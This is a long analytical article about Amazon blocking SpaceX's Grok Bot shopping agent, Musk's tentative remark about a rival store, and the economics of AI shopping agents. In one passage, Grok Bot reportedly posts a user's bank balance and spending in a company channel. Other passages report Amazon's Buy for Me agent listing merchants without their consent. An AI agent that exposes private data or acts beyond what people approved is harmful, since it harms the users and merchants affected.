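财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, leaves open whether Musk might be considering an e-commerce platform or only mocking Amazon. He had reasons to mock it either way, since SpaceX competes with Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and its Starlink satellites compete with Amazon's satellite internet network, Leo. 字母榜 was more definite and called the remark offhand, with no product plan behind it. That seems the better reading of the post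 alone, because the sentence begins with "maybe", the emoji makes it more tentative, and Musk was responding to a stranger's suggestion.

Musk had commented on the subject once before. When Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted that Amazon's ban on agents might give its competitors a rare opening, Musk replied, "Seriously". He was probably agreeing that Amazon was making a mistake, which is little evidence that he planned to open a store himself.

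Grok's account on X, where the chatbot answers users' questions, also stated that no store was confirmed. This accurately described what Musk had posted, but a chatbot's reply is not a company statement. There is no reason to think the model had access to unpublished plans, so it would probably have given the same answer if SpaceX had been working on a store in secret.

### The promise to cover losses

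Musk's firmest commitment that day was that SpaceX would fully compensate users if Grok Bot got a purchase wrong or leaked their card details. He was replying to the user who had booked a flight by sending the bot a photo of his credit card, and he added that this had not happened yet. *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), a report by the Argentine outlet RedUSERS, is timestamped 7:45 a.m. Eastern, so the promise probably came before the remark about a competitor. According to RedUSERS, the company's terms make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and do not mention refunds, and SpaceX had not confirmed the promise when asked. RedUSERS adds that Meta and OpenAI also hold users responsible, so Musk was offering more than usual, if SpaceX honours the promise. SpaceXAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated three days earlier, are an agreement with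 a subsidiary called SpaceXAI LLC. They require most disputes to go to courts in two Texas counties and have users give up class actions where the law allows. A customer with a wrongly ordered $40 lamp would therefore have Musk's public promise but no stated way to claim, and suing alone over that sum would hardly be worthwhile. It is also unclear which losses the promise covers. RedUSERS describes a case in which, according to the software executive Shane Mac, the bot confused two similarly named chats and posted his bank balance and spending in a company channel, which was neither a mistaken purchase nor a leaked card.

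### How the press reworded the remark

Mullick's report appeared about five and a half hours after Musk's post, under a headline in which Musk "hints at launching" an Amazon competitor. Someone who hints at something usually has it in mind already, but Musk had only wondered whether it would be a good idea. Mullick is more careful in the report itself, noting that the exchange does not establish that Musk had begun developing anything.

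On 16 October, 财联社 ran a headline saying Musk had responded that a competing shopping site should be built. The headline left out his "maybe", although the article included a "perhaps". The same day, Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, asked in its Malayalam headline whether the e-commerce platform X Shop was coming. Readers might have expected a product that a user had suggested only about a day earlier.

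The headline of DonanımHaber's *Amazon, Grok Bot’u engelledi*, an undated Turkish report, also says that Musk "may" set up a rival shopping platform. The Turkish verb can also mean that he is able to, and he already had the money to do so before the block. If the headline is a forecast, it needs evidence of a plan, which the post didn't provide.

Sakshi Post accurately reported on 17 October that X Shop was only a suggestion and that Musk had given no launch date. But the page's search-engine keywords include "X Shop launch date" and "X Shop launch news", which could still help spread a rumour of a launch and lead people searching for a date to an article that doesn't have one.

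Other outlets reported the remark without exaggerating it. The Mexican newspaper El Imparcial noted in the summary of *Elon Musk plantea crear un competidor de Amazon* (2026) that the comment does not amount to the announcement of a new platform. The article was published on 15 October, so this clarification was already available when more excited versions followed.

An announcement of a new store would normally contain at least some of the following, all of which were missing from Musk's post:

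- **A company.** "We" could have meant SpaceX, its X or AI businesses, or a new firm. Sakshi Post rendered it as "his companies", which is a guess.
- **Money.** Musk mentioned no budget, investor or purchase of an existing retailer.
- **A product.** Mullick lists three quite different possibilities: a marketplace on X, a service that connects shoppers with independent retailers, and an interface through which agents search and buy.
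- **Merchants.** Musk named nobody who would supply the goods, and did not say whether the store would hold stock of its own.
- **A date.** He gave none for a launch, or even for a decision on whether to go ahead.

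## The following days: how commentators judged a Musk store

Few people with a background in retail publicly judged the idea in the days after Musk's post. The start-up investor Paul Graham had made the best-known argument for a new rival to Amazon a week earlier, but he was writing about start-ups, not Musk. Duprey, an investment columnist at 24/7 Wall St., told readers on 22 October not to rule out a Musk store. An unsigned note for investors on the same site, published on the day of the post, treated it as a threat to Amazon but said it was unknown whether a store would ever appear. The main doubts came from unnamed "experts" cited by Anadolu Ajansı. No named retail analyst seems to have examined the idea in detail.

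### Graham's argument

Graham gave his view in a series of posts on X on 8 October. webindia123's *Paul Graham says Amazons AI agent restrictions could open door* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes them at length. He called Amazon's ban the first opportunity he had seen since Amazon's founding for a start-up to compete with it. He argued that people will want agents to buy things for them but won't want to use one that Amazon supplies. He extended the point to any business that bans agents, writing "Your usage restrictions are my opportunity," because a ban is a sign that customers want to use them.

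Graham invests in start-ups, so he has a professional interest in people founding them. His argument is still serious, but it depends on how many people want an outside agent to do their buying. Amazon's 350 million users of Alexa for Shopping are weak evidence against him. That assistant is already in the store and works there, so its popularity doesn't show what customers would choose if outside agents worked equally well.

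Figures from the end of November don't settle the matter either. In *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction*, Thompson (2026) quotes Stripe's chief economist, who said that spending through agents on Black Friday was nearly double that of the previous Friday. A third of the people who bought through an agent that day were doing so for the first time. These figures don't include a starting amount, and spending in a tiny market can double in a week. When Shopify reported that agents had brought its Shop app 3.3 times the sales of a year earlier, the analyst Eric Seufert asked whether this wasn't "utterly disappointing", given how few such purchases there could have been in 2025.

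Seufert expects outside agents mostly to find products and leave the customer to pay on the retailer's site. Thompson, whose site Stripe sponsors, thinks the debate focuses too much on payment and that an agent is most useful for working out what to buy. If they are right, a block at Amazon's checkout adds only a minute or two to a purchase, which gives customers little reason to change stores. A block on the whole site is more serious for Amazon, because an agent that can't read its listings will recommend products from other stores.

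A bigger gap in the argument is that, even if demand is strong, the ban helps every store that admits agents, and several large ones already did. A newcomer would have to beat Walmart and Shopify's merchants as well as Amazon. Amazon could also lift the ban at any time, and a store whose main attraction was admitting agents would then lose that advantage.

Graham could reply that Amazon can't afford to lift the block. Figures in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), support this. Companies such as Amazon and United Airlines earn money from advertisements and from extras like seat upgrades and extended warranties, all of which an agent can ignore. This income is 12% to 20% of their revenue but 100% to 127% of their operating profit. A share above 100% means that everything else the business sells loses money overall. The exact share depends on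 how one divides the costs, since the store needs goods to attract advertisers.

But the same figures are bad news for a rival. If Amazon makes little or nothing on goods, even with its enormous volume, a store designed for agents would be copying only the unprofitable part of the business. It would need lower costs than Amazon or another source of income.

### SpaceX's money

Duprey concedes that Musk's remark may be hyperbole. He still takes it seriously because SpaceX has the AI, the cash and the satellite network to go further, and because Musk has a history of founding companies to get round a problem.

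SpaceX took in $7.81 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first quarter as a public company. Amazon took in $200.61 billion in the same quarter, about 26 times as much. Excluding the $42.23 billion from its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's revenue was still about 20 times that of SpaceX.

Cash is a better measure of whether SpaceX could open a store, and the company had $100 billion. Amazon planned to spend about twice that, roughly $200 billion, on capital projects in 2026, but SpaceX wouldn't need to match that spending to open a store. Amazon's chief executive justified it with AI, chips, robotics and satellites, so much of it has nothing to do with retail, and a new store doesn't need a network as large as Amazon's on its first day. If SpaceX built 100 large warehouses at $200 million each (an invented but not absurd price), they would cost $20 billion, a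 fifth of its cash.

So SpaceX could pay for a start, but it has other plans for the money. It spent $18.37 billion on capital projects in that quarter, including $15.83 billion on computing for AI. At that rate, $100 billion would last a little over five quarters if no more came in, and less if SpaceX paid any of the $60 billion Cursor purchase in cash. In the statement that Duprey quotes, SpaceX said the cash gave it room to invest in its Starship rocket, Starlink satellites and AI infrastructure, but it didn't mention shops. It also still had a net loss of $541 million for the quarter.

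The possible gain also looks modest next to SpaceX's existing business. If a Musk store won sales equal to 1% of Amazon's non-cloud revenue, a remarkable result for a newcomer, it would sell about $1.6 billion of goods a quarter. If SpaceX bought and resold the goods, its revenue would rise by a fifth, but most of the money would go to suppliers and delivery firms. If it ran a marketplace and took a 15% commission, it would keep about $240 million, or 3% of its present revenue. Its AI business, by comparison, had added about $1.8 billion in quarterly revenue over the previous year, so a manager with $20 billion to spend would need a good reason to put it into warehouses.

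### Three kinds of store

Unnamed experts cited by Anadolu said that a platform backed by Musk's companies could compete with Amazon, but that a workable alternative would need more than an AI interface. The article doesn't list the other requirements. Mullick points to Amazon's merchants, warehouses and delivery services. A rival store would also have to accept returns of damaged goods and catch both sellers who never ship orders and buyers who falsely claim that orders never arrived.

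How much of this Musk would need depends on what he meant by a competitor.

| Kind of store | What it needs | What Musk's companies have | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retailer | Suppliers, stock, warehouses, delivery, returns, fraud control | Cash, Grok, X's audience | Almost everything physical |
| Marketplace on X | Merchants, payments, reviews, checks on sellers, a way to settle disputes | X's audience and advertising system, Grok, payment licences in most US states | Merchants, and buyers who trust them |
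| Agent that buys from independent shops | Access to the shops, correct prices and stock, payments, a way to put mistakes right | Grok Bot, with payments partly through Stripe's Link | Agreements with shops, and a refund procedure |

Of these, only a full retailer would replace Amazon for most of its customers, and it is the one Musk's companies are least prepared to run. They do have some experience of the business, as a supplier of AI to a retailer. In June 2026 the delivery company Gopuff launched a shopping assistant that runs on Grok and fills a customer's basket from a request such as food for a game-day party. Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026) reports that the goods come from Gopuff's own warehouses in as little as 15 minutes. Gopuff kept the warehouses, the drivers and the knowledge of what people buy, and it said that nobody can train Grok on its customers'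 data.

Customers expect fast delivery, which Amazon spent decades building and which is expensive to copy. The user who had suggested an X Shop later proposed another name, "Grokazon", and promised to sign up at once, according to 新智元's *马斯克：也许该给亚马逊添个对手，网友连名字都起好了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. His one request was that an X subscription should include fast delivery.

A marketplace avoids the need for most warehouses, because the sellers store and ship the goods themselves. X would then face the usual difficulty of attracting merchants and buyers at the same time, since each group goes where the other already is. It has an audience, but people who open X to read the news or argue about politics aren't necessarily looking to shop. It would also have to police its sellers from the first day, since a new marketplace with weak checks attracts sellers of counterfeits.

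The agent is by far the easiest to build, because Grok Bot already buys from other companies' shops. Shopify had just opened its catalogue to more agents, which was beginning to solve part of the access problem. The source of income is also clearer. Seufert expects agents to make money largely through advertising when they recommend products, and X already sells advertising. However, a Grok Bot that took money for recommendations would be a less trustworthy shopper, and users who pay at least $30 a month for it might object.

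Amazon has tried this form itself with Buy for Me, a feature launched in April 2025 that uses AI to place orders on other retailers' sites. By March 2026 the related catalogue held over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, according to 字母AI's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026). One merchant, a stationery shop, found that Amazon was showing its small stress ball as a large version that the shop didn't sell. Customers who received the small one asked the shop for refunds, and the owner had to explain that Amazon's AI had caused the mix-up. An agent without a warehouse still causes returns, and shops will not be happy to handle them.

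If Musk's remark leads to anything, this third form is the most likely, though it may have a more ambitious name. It would not solve the problem that started the exchange, because the bot still could not buy goods that only Amazon sells or return items its users had already bought there.

### When other networks tried to sell goods

X tried something similar when it was still called Twitter. In 2014 it began testing a "Buy" button that let people order a product from inside a post. It stopped developing the feature in 2016 and withdrew it in early 2017. Google went further and in 2013 launched a service, later called Google Express, that delivered goods from large retail chains. It folded the service into Google Shopping in 2019. Both companies had huge audiences and plenty of engineers, and Google had the money to continue for as long as it wanted.

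OpenAI's attempt is the most similar to Grok Bot, because people were already asking ChatGPT what to buy. Its Instant Checkout let them pay without leaving the chat. Axios reported that by June 2026 the company had scaled it back and was focusing on product comparison. This fits Seufert's expectation that agents will find products and shops will sell them.

TikTok did much better. It opened TikTok Shop to users across the United States in September 2023, and said it passed $100 million in sales there on Black Friday 2024. It had advantages that X lacks, including a parent company that had already built a large shopping business on its Chinese app, and many video makers who demonstrate products for a commission. It also paid for generous discounts and free delivery to attract buyers. So a social network can become a shop, but doing so is expensive. And $100 million was an exceptional day for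 TikTok, whereas Amazon's businesses outside the cloud took in about $1.7 billion on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

### What Musk did about earlier obstacles

Duprey is right that Musk has founded companies to get round a problem. He started SpaceX in 2002, after he had tried to buy rockets in Russia and found them too expensive. In December 2016 he complained on Twitter about traffic in Los Angeles and said he would build a tunnelling machine and "just start digging". People took it for a joke, but it became The Boring Company. Musk also co-founded OpenAI, grew disenchanted with it (Mollman, 2023), and then set up a competitor, xAI, which produced Grok. He had complained about Wikipedia for years before xAI added Grokipedia in 2025, an AI-written encyclopedia that the Washington Examiner's *Musk calls Bezos a ‘copy cat’ for new AI effort* (2025) describes as "Wikipedia-like".

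These cases show that Musk sometimes follows through on ideas he raises jokingly. In late 2017 he joked that The Boring Company would sell a flamethrower, and in early 2018 the company sold 20,000 of them at $500 each.

Other ideas of Musk's never became products. In 2018 he said he would create a site, perhaps called Pravda, where the public could rate the truthfulness of journalists and their articles. In November 2022 a commentator suggested that he produce his own phone if Apple and Google removed Twitter from their app stores. Musk replied that he hoped it wouldn't come to that, but that he would "make an alternative phone" if there was no other choice. A few days later he met Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and said afterward that Apple had never considered removing Twitter.

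The phone is the best comparison with the Amazon remark. In both cases a large company controlled the route to Musk's customers, another user suggested the product, and Musk took up the suggestion. Apple never carried out the removal, so whether Musk meant what he wrote was never tested, whereas Grok Bot's users were already seeing Amazon's warning. But Musk said he *would* make a phone under a stated condition, and he wrote only "maybe" about a store.

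Musk has also dealt with obstacles without building anything. In March 2022 he asked his followers whether the world needed a new platform to replace Twitter, but within weeks he was buying Twitter instead. In August 2025 he accused Apple of favouring OpenAI in its App Store rankings and said he would sue, as Fortune (2025) reported. His companies sued Apple and OpenAI later that month, and SpaceX did not start an app store. He could likewise buy an existing retailer or sue Amazon, and either would be quicker than building a store from nothing.

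The ideas Musk carried out could begin small, with one digging machine, one model or a batch of flamethrowers, but a general store is of little use until it has a great many products. This difference is a more useful guide than a probability worked out from his past remarks, because the companies that exist are famous and most of the remarks that led nowhere are forgotten. Even the successes took time. The Boring Company opened its first public tunnels in Las Vegas in 2021, more than four years after his complaint about traffic.

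### Amazon sells access to Grok

SpaceX and Amazon are business partners in AI but rivals in satellites, where SpaceX is far ahead. Starlink had 12 million subscribers by the second quarter of 2026, while Amazon's Leo had close to 400 satellites in orbit.

At the end of May 2026, AWS and SpaceX were discussing whether to offer Grok on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service through which businesses use AI models from many developers. Shopifreaks' *AWS in talks to add SpaceX’s Grok to Bedrock* (2026) reported that SpaceX had already delivered its models but that there was no launch date. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 15 June that customers could use the model. Grok 4.6 followed on 19 August, and Musk shared the news on X himself, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 lands on Amazon Bedrock, putting xAI inside AWS's AI storefront* (2026) records. Nine days later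 AWS added Grok 4.6 to its separate cloud for the US government. AWS's *xAI*, an undated documentation page, also lists a newer model, Grok 4.7.

While Amazon was blocking Grok Bot from its store, its cloud business was selling access to Grok models. The two policies are less contradictory than they look. On Bedrock, Amazon has agreed terms with the model's maker and earns money when customers use the model. In the store, it has no known agreement with SpaceX, and an agent may reduce its advertising income.

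The partnership probably wouldn't stop Musk from opening a store. Netflix has long run on AWS while competing with Amazon's own video service, and Amazon has willingly kept it as a customer. But the partnership does give SpaceX the cheaper option of negotiating an agreement to let Grok Bot shop on Amazon. The two companies went from reported talks to a product on sale in under three weeks. Even if this agreement took them a year, it would cost SpaceX much less than 100 warehouses.

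## November and December 2026: rising costs, more blocked sites and no store

Five days after his remark about a competitor, Musk called Grok Bot the fastest-growing product he had ever seen, speaking on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. That count predates the complaints about Amazon, so it can't show whether SpaceX lost customers because of the block. According to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026), Shotwell also said that businesses were the fastest-growing group of users. They use the bot for IT, sales, marketing and engineering, and little of that work involves buying things on Amazon.

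### The cut in usage limits

By the end of October this growth had become expensive. Over the Halloween weekend, subscribers found their weekly allowances running out much sooner than usual. One who had run out four days early asked Musk for a reset. Musk replied on 1 November that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’* treats this as an admission that he had deliberately limited the allowances, and the reply is hard to read any other way.

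Musk didn't say how large the cut was, but users' complaints give some idea. According to the French technology site Begeek, some users saw their recorded usage jump from 50% to 100%, in some cases overnight while the bot was idle, as would happen if SpaceX had halved the allowance. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) quotes another user who thought the cap had been halved. A third estimated that the effective price had tripled, which would mean a deeper cut. It is unclear whether SpaceX cut every plan or only the cheapest.

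Many of the complaints were about the lack of warning. "Rug pull" is slang for taking away something people have already paid for, and a subscriber who pays $30 a month for half the work is in effect paying more. When one user complained, Musk asked whether moving to a higher plan would be too expensive. Higher plans start at $100.

### What a purchase costs the agent's maker

An ordinary chatbot can answer a question in one step, but an agent uses paid computing at every step of a purchase. If the first store blocks the agent, the steps it took there bring in no revenue, and it has to start again at another one.

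A shopping service therefore needs enough income from each completed order to cover the computing for that order and for failed attempts. Musk has not published Grok Bot's costs or revenue, so the following numbers are invented. If each attempt uses $1 of computing and half of attempts end in a purchase, each completed order costs $2. The service might earn a 15% commission as a marketplace, or a 4% referral fee for sending the order to an independent shop.

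| Order | Income at 15% | Income at 4% | Computing per completed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 tube of toothpaste | $1.50 | $0.40 | $2 |
| $40 lamp | $6 | $1.60 | $2 |
| $200 vacuum cleaner | $30 | $8 | $2 |

At these rates, selling the vacuum cleaner would cover its costs either way, selling the lamp would do so only in a marketplace, and selling the toothpaste would lose money in both cases. The marketplace would also have to pay for fraud checks and customer service out of its 15%. Losing money on cheap items would be a problem for anyone who wants to replace Amazon, because people buy many of them there.

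Alternatively, subscriptions could pay for the computing. A customer on the $30 plan who completes five orders a month would use $10 worth of computing, and one who completes 20 would use $40 worth. The weekly allowance limits the loss on the second customer, but only by stopping the bot, perhaps four days before the week ends. Other companies with flat fees have the same problem. According to a June analysis cited by TechSpot, a customer who fully used a $200 ChatGPT plan could consume computing that OpenAI would sell to developers for $14,000. Developers' prices include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost would be lower, though probably still far above $200.

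Blocks raise these costs further because fewer of the bot's attempts succeed. If only one in four succeeds, the $2 in the table becomes $4. This is perhaps the best financial argument for a Musk store. SpaceX could design the store to give the bot prices, stock and delivery dates as plain data, so that it no longer had to work through pages designed for people. Each attempt would cost less, and fewer would fail. But a connection to other companies' catalogues, such as the one Shopify opened in October, offers much the same saving without the need for a warehouse.

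SpaceX also leases its computers to other companies. Its AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and much of the increase came from leasing data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk said customers were pursuing SpaceX "relentlessly" for more and were renewing at higher prices. The cost of running Grok Bot therefore includes the rent SpaceX could have charged for the same computers. Musk aims to divide the computing equally between SpaceX's own products and its customers, though he thought Grok Bot might eventually use most of it.

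For now, the bot brings in little by comparison. If all 800,000 users paid $30 a month, that would be $72 million a quarter, about 1% of the division's revenue. The figure could be several times higher, since some customers pay $100 or $200, but the same subscription also covers Cursor and the Grok apps. The division made an operating profit of $431 million, and Begeek notes that this was after $1.2 billion of exceptional costs from the Cursor acquisition. SpaceX can afford to subsidise Grok Bot for quite a while, but Musk's reply suggests that he doesn't want to.

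Meta has a similar problem with Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agent costly to run but expected computing to become ten times more efficient within a year, Osmonbekov reports. If SpaceX managed the same, the $2 in the table would fall to 20 cents, and even the toothpaste would be worth buying for a 4% fee. Present costs are therefore a reason to doubt that Musk will open a store in 2026, but not to rule one out for good.

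### Promoting the bot for gifts

On 1 November, the day he explained the cut, Musk also wrote that Grok Bot could now research and buy gifts, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Floats Amazon Rival After Grok Bots Get Blocked* (2026). So two weeks after Amazon's block, with the holiday season approaching, he was still promoting the bot for shopping even though the largest online store in the United States was apparently closed to it.

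Encouraging gift shopping makes sense even though Grok Bot is too expensive to serve, because a subscriber who buys six presents in December and otherwise leaves the bot alone is probably profitable. The expensive customers are more likely to be those who keep several bots working all day. Gifts also suit Musk's earlier advice to buy elsewhere, since the giver often has no particular product in mind and will accept a good substitute from another shop.

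### Amazon's view in the autumn

On Amazon's earnings call on 29 October, chief executive Andy Jassy said that few customers were shopping through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to a retailer directly. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) points out that he didn't name Muse, and there is no sign that he mentioned Grok Bot either.

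Jassy's criticism is partly circular, because an agent can't work well at Amazon if Amazon blocks it. He also argued that Amazon's own assistant already has a customer's past purchases, address and payment details. That is a real convenience, but an outside agent could match it if the customer let it into the account and Amazon did not object. His criticism is fairer when applied to other stores, where agents still make mistakes and can be slower than a person who knows what to buy.

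He did leave room for an agreement. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Amazon anticipates "working with horizontal agents", meaning general assistants that work across many shops, while Alexa for Shopping remains the main agent in its store. He had said something similar a year earlier, but Amazon had since blocked Muse and, by users' accounts, Grok Bot, so investors had reason to wonder how soon this cooperation would begin.

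Amazon was under little pressure to hurry. Zuckerberg had said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, that over a quarter of them shopped with it, and that the average purchase exceeded $200. If 2.5 million people each bought $200 of goods a month, they would spend $500 million, which Amazon's businesses outside the cloud take in about every seven hours. Grok Bot has far fewer users. If a quarter of them shopped in the same way, they would spend $40 million a month, or roughly half an hour of Amazon's sales. Even this may be too high, because business customers probably shop less than Muse's users.

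These figures also support Jassy's statement that outside agents had not caused Amazon's disappointing advertising results. Advertising revenue grew by 11% in the quarter, less than analysts had forecast, but agents with so few shoppers could hardly have made much difference to so large a business. Muse was less than two months old, however, and the risk to Amazon is that such agents will grow.

Meta, meanwhile, had found stores willing to work with it. Herrera lists Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy. Zuckerberg responded mildly to reluctant retailers, saying that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with them on terms that made sense for them. SpaceX doesn't appear to have announced comparable retail partners for Grok Bot. Without them, it depends more heavily on stores not objecting.

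### Refusals beyond Amazon

In late November Nikita Bier, who became X's head of product in 2025, said that shopping, travel and banking sites were refusing his agent apps. Musk asked whether Grok Bot was among the blocked apps, and Bier said it was.

Musk's question is a little surprising, because he had been answering complaints about Grok Bot and Amazon six weeks earlier. He may have been asking only about the travel and banking sites. If he meant all the blocked sites, he can't have been following the problem very closely, which would make it less likely that he was preparing a store to solve it, though one short question is weak evidence.

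Bier's answer matters more for adding airlines and banks to the list of blocked sites. A store owned by Musk wouldn't help a user whose bot can't check in for a flight or look up a bank balance. Graham argues that every ban is an opening for a competitor, but competing with these sites would also take a new airline and a new bank, which are even harder to start than a store.

Other evidence supports parts of this account. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) had already relayed a report of the trend from The Verge, a technology publication, on 18 October. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found retailers divided in November, with some accepting agents and others, including Amazon, blocking them. The best evidence on finance is a notice from American Express, which told customers that an AI agent that signs in with their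 credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). This notice comes from the company itself, whereas Bier described a customer's experience, but it applies to agents in general, not specifically to Grok Bot.

The number of sites that refused Grok Bot on purpose is unknown. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three explanations for a failed visit: the company has a security concern, its software mistakes the agent for a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk), or it has decided to keep agents out. All three can look the same to the user. A hotel whose site blocks Grok Bot by mistake might let it in if SpaceX asked, but a bank worried about stolen passwords probably wouldn't.

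The reports are also a poor guide to how often refusals happen. People post when a bot fails but seldom when it succeeds in booking a table, so a thousand complaints could come from a small fraction of visits or a large one. Measuring the rate properly would require sending the same agent to a fixed list of sites each month, with the same tasks, and counting the refusals. The reports do show that Amazon was not alone and that the problem had reached several industries by the end of November. Some users looked for ways around the blocks.

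### No store by the start of December

International Business Times reported on 21 November that Musk had announced no company, product, launch date or formal plan for online retail. His remark about a rival store was drawing new attention because people were sharing it again and suggesting names, and because of a recent article on the Chinese technology site 36Kr. An X-branded online store already sold clothes and other merchandise with the X and xAI brands, but its range was too narrow to compete with Amazon.

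By early December, Musk's companies seem to have made no further steps public, such as a senior hire from retail, a company filing or an agreement with merchants. Amazon does not appear to have announced a deal with SpaceX, changed its rules to admit Grok Bot, or even confirmed that it was blocking the bot. On 27 November, Slashdot still counted Amazon among the sites that blocked or limited AI agents.

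Seven weeks is a short time to start a retailer, and SpaceX could have been working on one privately. The lack of news is stronger evidence against some kinds of store than others. A small team could build a new shopping feature for Grok Bot without outsiders noticing, but to open a marketplace or a full retailer, SpaceX would first have to approach many merchants or suppliers, and one of them would probably mention it.

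## May a store refuse a customer's agent? The arguments and the alternatives

Gatekeeping is a platform's power to decide which companies' products may reach its customers, and on what terms. Amazon used this power against Muse and, according to users, against Grok Bot. Amazon's stated reasons are better than its critics usually admit, but most of them support setting conditions on agents more than banning them.

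### Amazon's case and the replies

Amazon mainly argues that an outside agent should identify itself and that its maker should accept the store's decision about whether to take part. DoNews reports that Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokeswoman, compared shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which usually need an arrangement with the restaurant or the airline. On this view, the customer's consent isn't enough because the store is also a party to the sale.

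The reply is that the customer has chosen the agent. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's menu to the public and often adds its own charges, whereas someone who sends Grok Bot to buy a lamp pays the listed price, gives their own address and may already be an Amazon customer. That is more like sending a neighbour with a shopping list, and few shops would turn the neighbour away. But an agent, unlike a neighbour, can shop for hundreds of thousands of people and take them all to another shop when the lamp is cheaper there. At that scale, it seems reasonable for a store to want to know whose agent it is dealing with.

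Whether the store should then let the agent in is a separate question. Amazon's robots.txt file disallows Anthropic's Claude-User, Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping and ChatGPT-User, according to DoNews, even though their makers have published all three names. More agents would probably identify themselves honestly to Amazon if doing so sometimes got them admitted.

Amazon's complaint about customers' credentials is based on a real risk, but Amazon could reduce it. Many websites let a customer connect an outside app without giving it a password. The customer signs in on the site itself and approves a list of permissions, and the site gives the app a token that works only for those permissions. A token for Grok Bot might allow returns and orders of up to $50, but not changes to the delivery address. Amazon has no duty to build this. Without it, an agent that needs to use a customer's account has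 to sign in much as the customer does, so the problem Amazon complains about exists partly because agents have no other way to connect.

An agent's mistakes can also cost the store money. If an agent orders the wrong lamp, Amazon has to deal with the return and the annoyed customer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Amazon earns $6 on each lamp a customer keeps and loses $10 on each one that comes back. If 5 out of 100 lamps come back when people order for themselves, Amazon makes $520. If 15 come back when agents order, it makes $360. The appeals court found Amazon's real evidence of such harm vague. Even if agents do cause more returns, Amazon could charge their makers for the excess. Musk has promised to compensate Grok Bot's users for its mistakes, but he doesn't seem to have offered stores anything.

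Critics suspect that Amazon's real reason for blocking agents is money. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) points to Amazon's advertising income, and Amazon also has its own assistant to promote. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail in 2025 that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that autumn that he had no idea whether Amazon would give in and sell through ChatGPT, but added, "If I were them, I would fight back."

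A company can profit from a sensible rule, so Amazon's profit motive doesn't show that its stated reasons are wrong. A better test would be how Amazon treats an agent that identifies itself, never holds a password, and has a maker who pays for its errors. If Amazon refused that agent too, its objections about security and mistakes would look like excuses. No outside shopping agent is known to have met all these conditions.

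### Amazon's agent in other people's shops

Amazon's Buy for Me has placed orders on other retailers' sites since April 2025. Neely (2026), in *Agentic commerce defaults*, accuses Amazon of demanding an openness from other companies' agents that it doesn't practise when its own agent uses other retailers' sites.

As Amazon describes the feature, a customer searches its store for something it doesn't sell and sees a listing taken from another shop's site. If the customer taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, shipping cost and payment method, Amazon's AI fills in the checkout on the other shop's site. That shop delivers the goods and handles any returns. A related programme, Shop Direct, displays the listings and can also send customers to the shop's site to buy there. PYMNTS's *Amazon Streamlines Direct Sales for Merchants* dates Shop Direct's launch to February 2025.

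Buy for Me and Shop Direct both grew quickly. In November 2025 Amazon said that Buy for Me covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000, according to GeekWire. In March 2026 Amazon said it covered tens of millions of the more than 100 million products in Shop Direct's catalogue.

Some of the 400,000 merchants in that catalogue had never signed up. Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand in California and had chosen not to sell on Amazon, found out she was included in December 2025, when orders arrived from an unfamiliar address ending in "buyforme.amazon". Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that many of the orders were for products she had sold out of or no longer made. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers also showed the wrong product, a pair of trousers.

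Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothes, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon. One of the brands she stocks forbids its retailers to sell there, so she had to explain that she hadn't listed them. Sammy Gorin, an artist, sells to shops through a password-protected part of her website, where orders are exempt from sales tax. She says she used Buy for Me to buy a product taken from those pages. It is unclear how Amazon got hold of it, but Amazon should want to find out, because it was suing Perplexity over password-protected accounts.

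Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, told Bloomberg that she hadn't worried about the odd email addresses at first because "We were getting customers." Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that people then began to complain because Amazon's listings didn't always match what she sold.

Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* later put the number of affected businesses at over 180. Both figures are tiny beside 400,000 merchants, but the survey counted only people who had noticed and cared enough to respond, so it doesn't measure how many others were in the same position.

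Amazon answered that taking part is optional, that it had received positive feedback and that businesses can leave at any time by email. When it launched Buy for Me, it had said that "brands have the choice if they want to participate".

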